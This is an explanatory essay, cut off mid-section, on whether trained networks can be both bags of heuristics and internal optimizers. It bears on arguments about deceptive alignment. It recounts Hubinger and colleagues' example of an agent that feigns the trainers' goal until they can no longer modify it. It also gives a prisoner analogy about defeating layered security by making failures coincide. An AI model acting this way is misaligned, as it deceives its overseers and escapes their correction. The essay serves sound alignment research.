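# Are "bag of heuristics" and "internal optimizer" exclusive descriptions of a trained network?

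## The two descriptions and the argument that sets them against each other

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers set these numbers by training the network, not by hand. They choose a score for good performance, show the network examples or let it act in some environment, and run a procedure (usually gradient descent) that makes small changes to the parameters to improve the score. The trained network is a *policy*, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does. One run of the network from input to output is a *forward pass*. A language model makes one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes.

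We can't tell from a network's good training scores how it produces its outputs. AI safety researchers have used two descriptions of what happens inside it. The first is a *bag of heuristics*, a system whose output comes from many heuristics acting together, with no single procedure covering all cases. A heuristic is a simple rule, learned or built in, that maps a limited pattern of input to an output and works in the conditions that shaped it. The second is an *internal optimizer*, a system that has an objective and searches for ways to achieve it.

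The choice between them matters for assessing the danger of *deceptive alignment*, sometimes called scheming, in which a system behaves as its trainers want during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Some sceptics argue that this is unlikely because only an optimizer could do it and trained networks are bags of heuristics. Their argument assumes that a system cannot be both an optimizer and a bag of heuristics.

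### Two senses of "optimizer"

*Search* means generating candidate actions or plans, scoring them, and using the scores to choose or refine. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this in his Alignment Newsletter in June 2019 with a procedure that looks through computer programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. Early on it may find programs made of heuristics, such as taking the centre square or completing a line that already has two marks. Later it may find minimax, an algorithm that, unlike the heuristic programs, searches every time it plays by working through the possible moves and the replies to them.

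The paper Shah was summarising, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), established the terms. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A system that meets this narrow definition is a *search-based optimizer*.

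The definition is about a system's internal structure, not its results. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm that searches for ways to do so, because the human who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same of image classifiers, which training has optimized to make few errors but which generally don't optimize anything themselves.

Gradient descent does meet the definition, since it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the resulting network also searches for options that score high on an internal objective, the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". Its objective, the mesa-objective, is whatever happened to produce good performance in training, and it need not match the score the trainers chose. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers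 to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

In a wider sense of the word, an optimizer need not search for ways to reach its goal. An *optimizing system* is one that reliably moves towards a small set of target states from many starting points and despite disturbance, whatever its mechanism. A heat-seeking missile arguably qualifies, though it cannot try out every path to its target and compare them. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) concludes that a missile that steers by explicit formulae lacks a "goal" in the mesa-optimizer sense, however well it homes in. Such devices are *controllers*, which steer a quantity by reacting to feedback, without comparing candidate plans. The same machine can therefore be an optimizer in the wide sense but not in the narrow one, and writers do not always make clear which they mean.

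Hubinger and colleagues did not treat their definition of "optimizer" as final, and conceded that no general and precise one exists. In a footnote, they added that their real worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They were assuming that search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective, but said it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. If something other than search can give a network such an objective, then showing that the network does not search would not prove it harmless.

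In the paper, deceptive alignment is one thing that a mesa-optimizer might do. The example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. The trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will play five episodes, and the trainers can alter it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and to B in the rest, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows all this therefore does better by its own objective if it pretends to pursue A until the trainers can no longer alter it.

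Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for such behaviour. The system needs an objective that extends across parameter updates. It must be able to model that training is selecting it for some base objective, and have some idea what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. Search enters this list only through the word "mesa-optimizer", which appears in the statement of each condition.

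### Where the contrast comes from

The paper itself contrasts heuristics with optimizers. Developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, so Hubinger and colleagues expected most of the optimization to happen during training, which would leave "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics rather than a mesa-optimizer". They also offered a small model of when training might favor a mesa-optimizer instead.

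Suppose an environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the space of candidates. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a network that does $x$ bits of searching for itself in every situation it meets. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into ready-made tuning, and training has to spread them over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

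$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this sum largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$. If each further bit of search ability costs more than the one before, a more varied environment calls for more search.

Suppose, for illustration, that $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 situations, the best value of $x$ is 5, and tuning adds 997.5 bits per situation. With 100 situations, the best value is 50, and tuning adds 75 bits per situation. With 200 situations, search uses all 10,000 bits.

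Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and a commenter on the paper's forum version objected to one of them, the assumption that the optimization work needed to build a searcher does not depend on the environment. The commenter argued that a practical searcher has to carry knowledge of its domain, or it will redo work that training has already done. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that the amount of work is "relatively independent" of the environment. The objection is fair, and it weakens the prediction that varied environments favour search. It does not undermine another result, that with 100 situations the best network in the example combines tuned responses and search in comparable amounts. The model contrasts two places where optimization work can happen, but it allows training to divide the work between them.

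Some of the paper's examples also combine optimization with heuristics. The programs it lists as the best current players of Go, chess and shogi, such as AlphaZero, use a hard-coded tree search guided by learned heuristics. According to the paper, plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, whereas human behaviour results from both such heuristics and optimization algorithms in the brain.

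*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the relevant part of the paper as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted it to the Alignment Forum, suggested that a plain network could hardly learn to play chess well without learning something like a tree search. The opposition became sharper in the comments, where Shah disagreed. He argued that with sufficient capacity and training time (he mentioned all the computing resources in the world) one could get "a very large bundle of learned heuristics that plays chess well". He also claimed that heuristics alone are enough for arbitrary levels of performance, even if adding hard-coded search would improve the result. Another commenter answered with a game built on a cryptographic hash function, in which heuristics seem useless, and Shah narrowed his claim to "realistic" tasks, a class he said he did not yet know how to define. Without a definition,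 the claim is hard to refute, because a defender can always dismiss an awkward task as unrealistic.

Independently of his first point, Shah thought it plausible that training would produce systems with broad capabilities, usable in fairly new domains, that do not divide into "two clean parts", an objective and the capabilities that serve it. Such a system would have no single obvious objective that it pursues in unfamiliar conditions. He gave the example of people, who are often unsure what their goals are. Someone who sets out to have a family may later decide that a life of public service is more fulfilling. A system like this might still search a great deal, so finding that it has no clean objective would not show that it does no search.

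In this thread, Shah used the phrase "bag of heuristics" when discussing ordinary learning algorithms, as distinct from the models they produce. The algorithms did not look like search to him, but he would not call them "just a bag of heuristics" either, and he noted that their objective is easy to see. (Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, count gradient descent as search.) Shah's usage therefore left room for systems that fit neither label.

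He wrote that he was trying to forecast what such systems would look like, and that the ones he had in mind could well be more dangerous than those in the paper, for instance because they might change their objective. He added that they might also be safer. In the newsletter of the same month, he wrote that misaligned mesa-optimizers were his chief worry about existential risk from AI, and that mesa-optimizers were quite likely to arise if anyone built artificial general intelligence. He was moderately optimistic overall. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said that he partially endorsed arguments that AI will be safe by default. Later, as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up with catastrophic goals by default, but that the suggestive arguments justified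 a significant effort to prevent it. He did not infer safety from the presence of heuristics in any of these statements.

### The sceptical argument

The inference from heuristics to safety needs more than Shah supplied. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Trained neural networks are bags of heuristics.
2. Nothing is both a bag of heuristics and an optimizer.
3. Deceptive alignment requires an optimizer.
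4. So deceptive alignment in trained neural networks is unlikely.

If the premises held strictly, deceptive alignment would be impossible. The conclusion is weaker because premise 1 is an empirical generalisation, which its defenders would hold with some probability and perhaps with exceptions.

The question here is whether premise 2 is true, because the conclusion does not follow without it. If researchers examine a network and find heuristics wherever they look, that supports premise 1, but it is evidence against an optimizer only if heuristics and an optimizer cannot coexist.

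The argument also needs "optimizer" to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. In the wide sense, premise 3 is easy to accept, because a system that schemes would have to steer towards some outcome across many circumstances, but premise 2 is false, because an optimizing system may have any mechanism. In the narrow sense, premise 2 becomes a serious claim, but premise 3 becomes doubtful. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that humans do not meet the 2019 definition, because the brain probably contains no explicit objective function that people try to maximise. If the post is right about the brain, a schemer does not have to be a search-based optimizer, since humans can certainly feign loyalty. Whether the best-known sceptical case, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, or Joe Carlsmith's analysis of scheming depends on premise 2 is a separate question.

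### Four readings of "exclusive"

Premise 2 would be true by definition if a bag of heuristics had no single procedure covering all cases and an optimizer had to settle every case by the same search. But under the 2019 definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches for options that score high on an internal objective, whatever else it does and whatever the search is made of. AlphaZero meets this definition with all its learned heuristics in place. To get a contradiction, the sceptic has to make one of the definitions stricter, which makes premise 1 or premise 3 harder to defend.

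More plausibly, the two are rival mechanisms at one level of description. A calculator might find 7 × 8 by looking it up in a stored table or by adding up eight sevens, and an engineer could open the case and see which. The phrase "rather than a mesa-optimizer" in the 2019 paper reads most naturally this way. Whether one mechanism excludes the other is then a factual question about a particular computation, and the answer may not hold for the whole machine. A calculator could look up small products and work out large ones. Some networks search by design. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, which runs a tree search over its own learned representation of the environment as part of computing its output. On this reading, the open question is which mechanism training produces when nobody builds one in.

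The two descriptions could also be compatible because they apply at different *levels of description*, such as a system's physical parts, its algorithm, or its goals. The discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* contains a test case, a small network trained in a toy world of chests and keys. According to the post's author, the network runs on one simple heuristic, heading for a key whenever one is in sight and following the wall when the board has none. An observer would at first take it for a system that searches for ways to get more keys, but the author concludes that the heuristic is the better model and should replace talk of an optimizer. Someone who favours the levels reading would reply that the network does steer towards keys and that the heuristic explains how. The two sides could agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whether the goal-level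 description is useful.

Or the terms may mark two ends of a scale. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that mesa-optimization grows gradually as models become more powerful, and that anyone looking for it should expect a messy stack of heuristics combined with search. Human decisions may be like this. The person who proposed the chests-and-keys example suggests that people usually weigh three or four alternatives at most, and that heuristics do most of the deciding by bringing those few to mind. On this reading, premise 2 is false as it stands. A sceptic could replace it with the claim that the more a network relies on heuristics, the less it optimizes.

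However, the danger may not shrink in proportion to the share of time a network spends optimizing. A commenter on the same post imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads and socialises, and would leave only if she happened upon an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour watching the guards and working out how to escape, so he is about 96% Carol. Now suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol has a 99.999% chance of staying inside, because all five layers would have to fail by chance at the same moment. Bob, like Alice, will try to make them fail together, so the failures are no longer independent and the 99.999% figure does not apply to him. A network that optimizes for a small part of its running time could resemble Bob. The example does not establish that such networks arise, but it does show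 that "mostly heuristics" does not imply "mostly safe".

A reply in that discussion agreed that the argument for risk does not depend on how one defines a mesa-optimizer, but noted that the remedies often do. For example, a tool that searches a network's parameters for an explicit objective could work on Alice but miss Bob.

### Three questions for a concrete system

Which reading fits is something to settle system by system, and the same three questions apply to a thermostat, an insect or a language model working through a long task:

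1. How does the mechanism work?
2. Which definitions of "optimizer" does it meet?
3. What does each description predict when conditions change?

Testing a network under changed conditions may fail to separate the two descriptions, even when the result looks revealing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its testers then put it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it goes to the red objects, it has learned something other than what its trainers intended. But this does not show whether it searches, because the rule "move towards red" leads to the same place as a planner whose objective is to reach something red.

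Putting a wall between the agent and the red object is a better test. The planner should find a way round it, while an agent with only the bare rule would get stuck against it. A larger bag of heuristics that includes a rule for following walls would solve some layouts and get stuck in others, and where it gets stuck is evidence of which rules it contains. If the bag has enough rules to solve every maze anyone can think to build, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour, and only examining the mechanism could tell them apart.

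## Thermostats and engine governors: purpose without search

A steam engine in a mill has to turn at a steady speed even though the steam pressure and the load keep changing. James Watt's eighteenth-century centrifugal governor keeps the speed steady with a few moving parts. The engine turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends hang from it. If workers disconnect some of the machinery, the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster, and the balls swing outwards and rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so the rising arms partly close it. With less steam the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens a little, until the speed and the valve settle. If the load grows, the same parts move the other way.

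Engineers call this *negative feedback* because the effect of a deviation feeds back into the device and reduces the deviation. No part of the governor generates possible valve settings and compares them. The speed it should hold depends on the weight of the balls and the proportions of the arms and linkage, and the governor contains no separate record of that speed.

### Purpose as control by error

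*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) explained purpose in terms of negative feedback. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a wartime device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. The 1943 essay became a founding text of cybernetics, which applied the same analysis to machines, animals and people.

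The essay relates what an object does to what happens to it, and ignores its internal structure. Among objects that act under their own energy, it counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards some final condition. Rosenblueth and his co-authors admitted that this was vague, and used contrasts to clarify it. A clock serves its designer's purpose, but its movement has no final condition to reach. A soldier can aim a gun at something or fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different, because signals from the target correct its course on the way.

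They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour of this last kind, which is controlled by the difference between the object's present state and the state interpreted as its goal. Teleology had a bad reputation because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one. The torpedo's behaviour doesn't require this, because the error that moves its rudder comes before the movement.

The essay also distinguishes an amoeba, which only follows a source, from a cat, which runs towards where the mouse will be. It does not address whether the cat compares several routes or applies one rule for aiming ahead. A method that ignores internal structure could not determine this, so behaviour can be "purposeful" in this sense with or without search.

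The philosopher Tim van Gelder later used the governor to argue against the view that thinking is computation. In 1995 he compared it with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and repeat. Watt's device doesn't follow these steps. Its arms and the engine influence each other continuously, in a way that differential equations describe. In Tonneau's summary, van Gelder presented the governor as a machine without representations and suggested that cognition is more like the governor than like a digital computer. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) developed this suggestion into a general hypothesis about cognitive agents.

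Some critics reply that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. Mitchell argues in *Theories of structure versus theories of change* that a full account of cognition needs both computational and dynamical notions, and must explain how information-processing structures emerge in dynamical systems. Her position seems stronger, because differential equations also describe the circuits of a digital computer, so a dynamical description at one level doesn't settle what a system computes at another. The governor shows only that a system can hold a quantity steady without internal calculation.

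### A thermostat in numbers

Let $T$ be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius, with time in hours. A simple proportional thermostat obeys

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -a\,(T - T_{\text{out}}) + k\,(T_{\text{target}} - T).$$

The first term is the heat that leaks through the walls, which grows with the difference between inside and outside. The second is the heating, which grows with the shortfall from the target. (Above the target it turns negative, and the device cools the room.) The room settles where the two terms cancel, at

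$$T^{*} = \frac{a\,T_{\text{out}} + k\,T_{\text{target}}}{a + k}.$$

With $a = 0.1$, $k = 0.9$ and a target of 20, the room settles at $0.1\,T_{\text{out}} + 18$, which is 18.5 when it is 5 degrees outside and 17.5 when it is −5. A ten-degree drop outside therefore cools the room by only one degree. A heater with a fixed output, set to hold 18.5 in the milder weather, would let the room fall to 8.5 in the colder weather.

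The room also recovers from disturbances inside. Its distance from the resting temperature shrinks by about 63% every hour. If it is 5 degrees outside and an open window cools the room to 10, the room is back at about 18.1 three hours after the window closes. At each moment, the device only multiplies one error by one constant. It does not search for a way to restore the temperature by comparing heat settings or forecasting their effects, and it does not measure the temperature outside.

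Someone who knew only that the thermostat "aims at 20 degrees" would predict the recovery but get several other things wrong. In cold weather the room never reaches 20, because at 20 the heating would be zero. Raising $k$ to 9.9 brings the room to 19.85 when it is 5 degrees outside, but no finite $k$ brings it to 20. If a lamp beside the sensor makes it read five degrees too high, the room settles at 14. A planner with a model of the room might work out that the lamp caused the false reading, but the thermostat just applies its rule to that reading.

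Delay can also make it fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, and swings wider each time until it misses. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The thermostat would behave the same way if it took a reading only every three hours and kept its heating or cooling constant in between. A deviation of 1 degree would become 1.6 degrees in the opposite direction by the next reading, then 2.5, then 4, switching direction each time.

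### Which definitions include the thermostat

The thermostat is not a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented target and an internal search for ways to reach it. The dial explicitly represents a target, but the thermostat does not search for ways to reach it.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* classifies a thermostat as a controller. In Demski's account, a selection process can try any option in a given space, trying one does not change the value of the others, and only the final choice matters. A controller gets one path through the world, and every step matters. An observer therefore has to decide which other paths to compare with the actual one to say how much a thermostat achieves. A chess program combines control and selection. It is a controller because every move affects the game, but it picks each move by selection. An engineer might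 also choose the value 0.9 for $k$ by testing hundreds of values in a simulation, in which case selection produced the controller and then stopped. Demski suspects that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object.

Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, distinguishes search over things in the world from search over a representation of them. Suppose someone wants to pick from a pile the heaviest rock that does not outweigh a reference weight. They can compare the rocks on a balance, one after another, and keep the best so far. Or they can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers. The first is search in the territory, and the second is search in a map. Wentworth counts thermostats, and even water flowing downhill, as searching in the territory.

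That stretches the word "search". The person with the balance compares rocks with each other, but the thermostat compares only the room's temperature with the target, not different heat settings. A better example of search in the territory is the Homeostat, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby built in 1947 from four interconnected electrical units. When a disturbance drove the currents out of bounds, the machine changed its own settings at random until it found a stable pattern. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes it as embodying a model of goal-directed search.

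Wentworth's point about maps is more useful here. Once the rocks' weights are in a spreadsheet, its owner can answer new questions, such as which rocks together weigh ten kilograms, without going back to the pile. A system with an internal map should therefore cope better when the task changes. A thermostat can regulate a bathtub instead of a room, but its task is still to keep one temperature near a set value.

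*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an "optimizing system", which is the wide sense of "optimizer". The definition applies to a whole physical system, such as the room, heater and weather together, and requires the target set to be much smaller than the set of starting configurations, which Flint calls the basin of attraction. One of his examples of recovery from disturbance is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If a programmer overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer.

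The heated room qualifies because, while the weather stays between −5 and 5 degrees, it moves from any ordinary temperature into the band between 17.5 and 18.5, and returns there after someone opens a window. Like every such system, it has limits. If the heater can add at most 3 degrees an hour, each degree that the outside temperature falls below about −13 lowers the room's temperature by a full degree.

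In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan argues against the idea that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. This definition includes too much, since it implies that a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle and that Filan's liver optimizes his bank balance, because he could earn nothing without it. He later noticed that the definition also excludes some real optimizers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes how this can happen when a backup would have produced the same result without the optimizer.

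Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. The definition includes a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from wherever someone puts it.

| Definition of an optimizer or of purpose | Bottle cap | Ball in a valley | Thermostat |
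|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for options that score high on an internal objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | no | no | no |
| Makes an outcome score higher than it would otherwise (the idea Filan rejects) | yes | yes | yes |
| Acts under its own energy and corrects its error by feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | no | no | yes |
| Moves to a small target set despite disturbance (Flint) | no | yes | yes |

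Flint accepts the ball as a weak case on a continuous scale. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. He also asks whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Turning a dial gives the thermostat a new target, but no tiny change to the ball will make it settle halfway up the slope.

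A reviewer commenting below Flint's essay objects that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that an agent can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in, and that a definition without this requirement groups AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. The objection seems right about danger, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that a system can steer reliably without search.

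### Does a good regulator need a model?

A well-known theorem seems to imply that the thermostat contains more than its rule. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that anyone designing the best and simplest regulator must make a model of the system it regulates. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* sets out what they proved.

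There are three variables: the state of the system $S$, the regulator's action $R$, and an outcome $Z$ that depends on both. The regulator observes $S$ perfectly. To be "good" it must make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z),$$

a measure of spread that is zero when one outcome is certain. It must also avoid needless randomness. Suppose it is 5 or −5 degrees outside with equal probability. A regulator that adds 1.5 degrees of heat an hour in the first case and 2.5 in the second keeps the room in the earlier example at exactly 20, with an entropy of zero.

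By the theorem, a good regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B. If it always chose the action whose outcome was already more likely overall, the distribution of outcomes would become more lopsided and its entropy would fall, so the original regulator was not the best. If both actions lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random is needless and violates the second requirement.

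This result is much weaker than the title suggests. The function may be constant, in which case the regulator ignores the system. Entropy also doesn't depend on the outcomes' values. In the two kinds of weather, the proportional thermostat leaves the room at 18.5 or 17.5, and the fixed heater leaves it at 18.5 or 8.5. Each has two equally likely outcomes and so an entropy of one bit, which makes the thermostat no better by this measure. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper.

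Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, drops two of the assumptions. The regulator may observe only part of its environment, and chance may affect the outcome. A good regulator must still act deterministically on what it observes, and it must respond the same way to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the state of the system. If "sleet" and "frost" in a weather report imply the same odds of a very cold night, both must produce the same heat setting. Such a regulator behaves as if it had calculated the odds, but Harwood stresses that the result concerns behaviour, not structure. A list of weather reports with a setting beside each would satisfy it. A commenter adds that the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary room thermostat, because the thermostat responds to the outcome, the room's temperature, which the theorem's regulator never observes.

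*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) does cover such feedback devices, by changing what "model" means. In this paper, an agent is a good regulator if the agent and its environment have at least one set of joint states that lies entirely within acceptable limits and that they never leave once they enter it. The paper proves that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives input. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they are supplied by the observer's interpretation. None of these theorems shows that a thermostat contains a search process, and only on a generous reading do they show that it contains a model.

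### Should "mesa-optimizer" require search?

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski (2021) argued that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer would not require explicit search. He proposed the broader term "mesa-controller" for a trained system that steers effectively towards an objective by any means, including thermostat-like or memorised strategies. He reasoned that a system that searches and one that does not are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same.

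He also doubted that anyone could say where search ends. Brute-force search tries every option, and a cleverer search skips most of them. Newton's method makes a series of guesses, but it uses the structure of the problem to make each one much better than the last. Calculus can give the answer directly, and a lookup table stores it. Demski saw no point on this continuum where the danger would stop. A system that calculates its plans directly can still keep its knowledge of the world separate from its goal. Training could then improve the knowledge without correcting the goal, and Demski considered this separation a critical ingredient of deception.

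Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out that the wider term covers any highly competent policy, and preferred to say "competent policy". Demski accepted that the term was too broad. He tried to exclude wholly "myopic" systems, such as one that aims only to answer the current question, but he was not sure how to define "myopic".

Arguments that depend on search also don't carry over to a broad definition. Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour search partly because a search procedure is a more compact way to get good behaviour in many situations than a large collection of memorised responses. One of the paper's authors gave Demski another reason to restrict the definition to search. Given a very different input, a system that searches will still select whatever scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The author had little confidence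 in this, but the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor fits the pattern. Demski asked why a network would memorise effective strategies for an objective it had never been trained on. He granted that a system which does not represent its goal explicitly has little reason to be misaligned in one consistent direction.

So the wide definition covers more of the systems that might do harm, but is less useful for explaining why training would produce them or predicting what they would do in new conditions. A sceptic can fairly ask for a separate argument that a controller without search could come to pursue the wrong goal competently. Demski's example of a guided missile suggests that such an argument could succeed. The missile may track its target in a simple model of the world and steer by formula, in which case it would have an explicit goal but do no search.

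The thermostat is a much simpler case. One rule turns on heating below 20 degrees, and another turns on cooling above it. Together with a room, these two heuristics form an optimizing system, though not one that searches. The thermostat is therefore a counterexample to the sceptic's second premise, but only in the wide sense of "optimizer", which doesn't require search.

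## A digger wasp and a giant lookup table: does behaviour reveal what is inside?

Anyone can inspect the rule in a thermostat, but observers of an animal or a trained network usually see the behaviour first and have to infer the mechanism from it. A popular story about a wasp shows how easily this inference goes wrong.

### The wasp that repeats herself

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket and takes it to her burrow as food for her larvae. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside, comes out and drags it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes inside again instead of pulling it straight in. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, she did this forty times in a row. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent,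 and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over three decades.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repeats in 1879, for a single wasp. That wasp's neighbours were just as persistent, but in another colony of the same species the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after a few trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested an American wasp, which abandoned the extra visit after a handful of repeats. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source describes it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

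Jane Brockmann's study, published in 1985, is the most systematic test in Keijzer's history. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places, up to eight centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times and ten broke the routine. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

The repetition may also be less foolish than it looks. Some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they couldn't skip it without finding another way to turn. Brockmann thought that prey pulled in backwards could easily get stuck. A related species keeps several nests and adjusts how much food it brings to each according to what it found on a single inspection up to a day earlier.

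A system is *brittle* to a disturbance if the disturbance is small but stops the system from reaching an outcome it otherwise reaches reliably. The same wasp can be robust to one disturbance and brittle to another. Brockmann's wasps usually found prey that she had moved, but twelve of them restarted the routine every time they fetched it.

Three rules would produce the loop: if the cricket is on the threshold, go inside; if it is there when you come out, drag it in; if it is missing, fetch it to the threshold. A wasp that breaks the loop need not be planning, because a fourth rule that drops the visit after several repeats would have the same effect. An animal that did compare its options might still inspect the burrow fifteen times if a parasite could have entered since the last visit. The cricket test therefore shows something about what triggers the wasp's actions, but not whether she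 searches through possible actions.

### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines the opposite case, a machine that behaves flexibly but only retrieves stored replies. The machine has to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. Block supposes that a team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say.

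When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues like this for the whole hour.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, its table would need about $10^{90}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle, because his claim is about the concept of intelligence. He argues that being able to reply sensibly to anything is not sufficient for intelligence, since this machine can do that and "has the intelligence of a toaster".

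One objection is that the intelligence of any machine would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own. If the table produces a clever pun, however, some programmer thought of that pun. He also extends the example to a robot. If its senses can register only a finite number of inputs, the programmers could in principle store an action for every sequence of them.

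The table is an extreme bag of heuristics, with a separate rule for each history. The machine only checks which stored conversations match what has been typed so far. It does not score possible replies against an objective, so it is not a search-based optimizer. A robot built this way could still be an optimizing system in the wide sense, if its stored actions led to the same result from many starting points. If the programmers had copied the responses of someone who was hiding a plan, the robot would deceive people about the plan and carry it out. This counts against the sceptic's third premise in its narrow sense, although it doesn't show that training would produce such a table.

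### Levels and stances

"It talks like Aunt Bertha" and "it looks up replies in a table" can both be true of Block's machine because they describe it at different levels. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three such levels in his 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. A pocket calculator, for example, might compute the product of two numbers. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the procedure, such as looking up the product or adding repeatedly. The implementational level covers the circuits or gears that carry out the procedure.

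Dennett similarly distinguished three strategies for predicting a system, which he called stances. His example in *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a computer that plays chess. From the *physical stance*, one would predict its next move by following the energy from the keys through all its parts. This would work in principle but be absurdly laborious, and people normally take this stance only when something breaks, for example when the machine isn't plugged in. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the machine works as its designer intended and predicts the move from the program. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and expects a good move. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, mentions that Dennett sometimes takes this stance even towards a thermostat.

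"Bag of heuristics" and "search-based optimizer" each describe an algorithm. "It is trying to win" describes the system from the intentional stance, and may predict its moves well whichever algorithm produces them.

### Are goals only in the observer's eye?

If people attribute goals because doing so helps them predict behaviour, the goals might seem to exist only in the observer's mind. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) attributes a similar view about beliefs to the philosopher Richard Rorty and answers it with six pictures, each made of 900 dots. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white dots in each row to form five black bars. It also added random noise, very little in one picture and so much in another that nobody could make out the bars.

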